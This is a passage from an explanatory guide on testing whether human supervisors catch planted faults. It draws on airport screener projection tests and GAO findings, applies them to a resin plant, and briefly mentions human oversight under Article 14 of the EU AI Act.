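The next step is to find out whether one supervisor failed or all of them did. Under European Union rules, airport screeners whose projection scores fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. This is reasonable if the score is reliable, but with small samples the wrong people are sent for training. Suppose that every screener catches 85% of fictitious items on average and the minimum is 80%. With 50 items each, about 12 in every 100 screeners will fall below the minimum by chance. Nearly all of them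 will score higher next time, so the training will seem to have worked. With 345 items, the average number that screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw in half a year, fewer than one in 100 will fall below it.

Testing screeners on many items doesn't guarantee a useful score. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, 333 cabin screeners found the fictitious items so easy that nearly all of them scored close to the maximum, and seven months of data were not enough to distinguish reliably between them. With a harder set for checked baggage, about a month of data was enough. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They found that about 100 items gave a first indication of a screener's performance, but that decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required between 159 and 324. Most screeners had not seen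 that many by the end of the study.

If most supervisors fail the test, retraining them individually is probably a waste of money. The plant should check, for each missed fault, whether the reading that would have revealed it was on the screen, whether the supervisor opened it and whether they understood it, because each of these failures needs a different remedy. If supervisors saw the fault but kept quiet, the plant should find out how managers treated the last person who stopped production.

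Somebody with the authority to make these changes has to see the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2016 that individual airports had not sent complete projection results to the national database in any of the years it examined. This limited how much the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, could use the results to improve training. The tests can also be faulty. A later GAO report noted that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015. If a test gives surprisingly good results, it is worth asking a few supervisors whether they could tell which faults were planted.

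The plant should set the pass mark before the first test, as a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate, because it is tempting to lower the standard after seeing the results. After the changes, it should test again with new faults and the same pass mark.

The plant should also decide in advance what happens after a second failure. After one, it should stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard and ask whether the process would be acceptable with nobody watching. If it would, the plant can give the person more useful work. If not, the process needs another safeguard or has to stop. Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, dropping the supervisor isn't an option, so the provider has to change the system or the job until people can do the job. In the resin plant, sending all 1,000 batches to the laboratory at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a year. The managers can compare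 that with the losses from missed faults.
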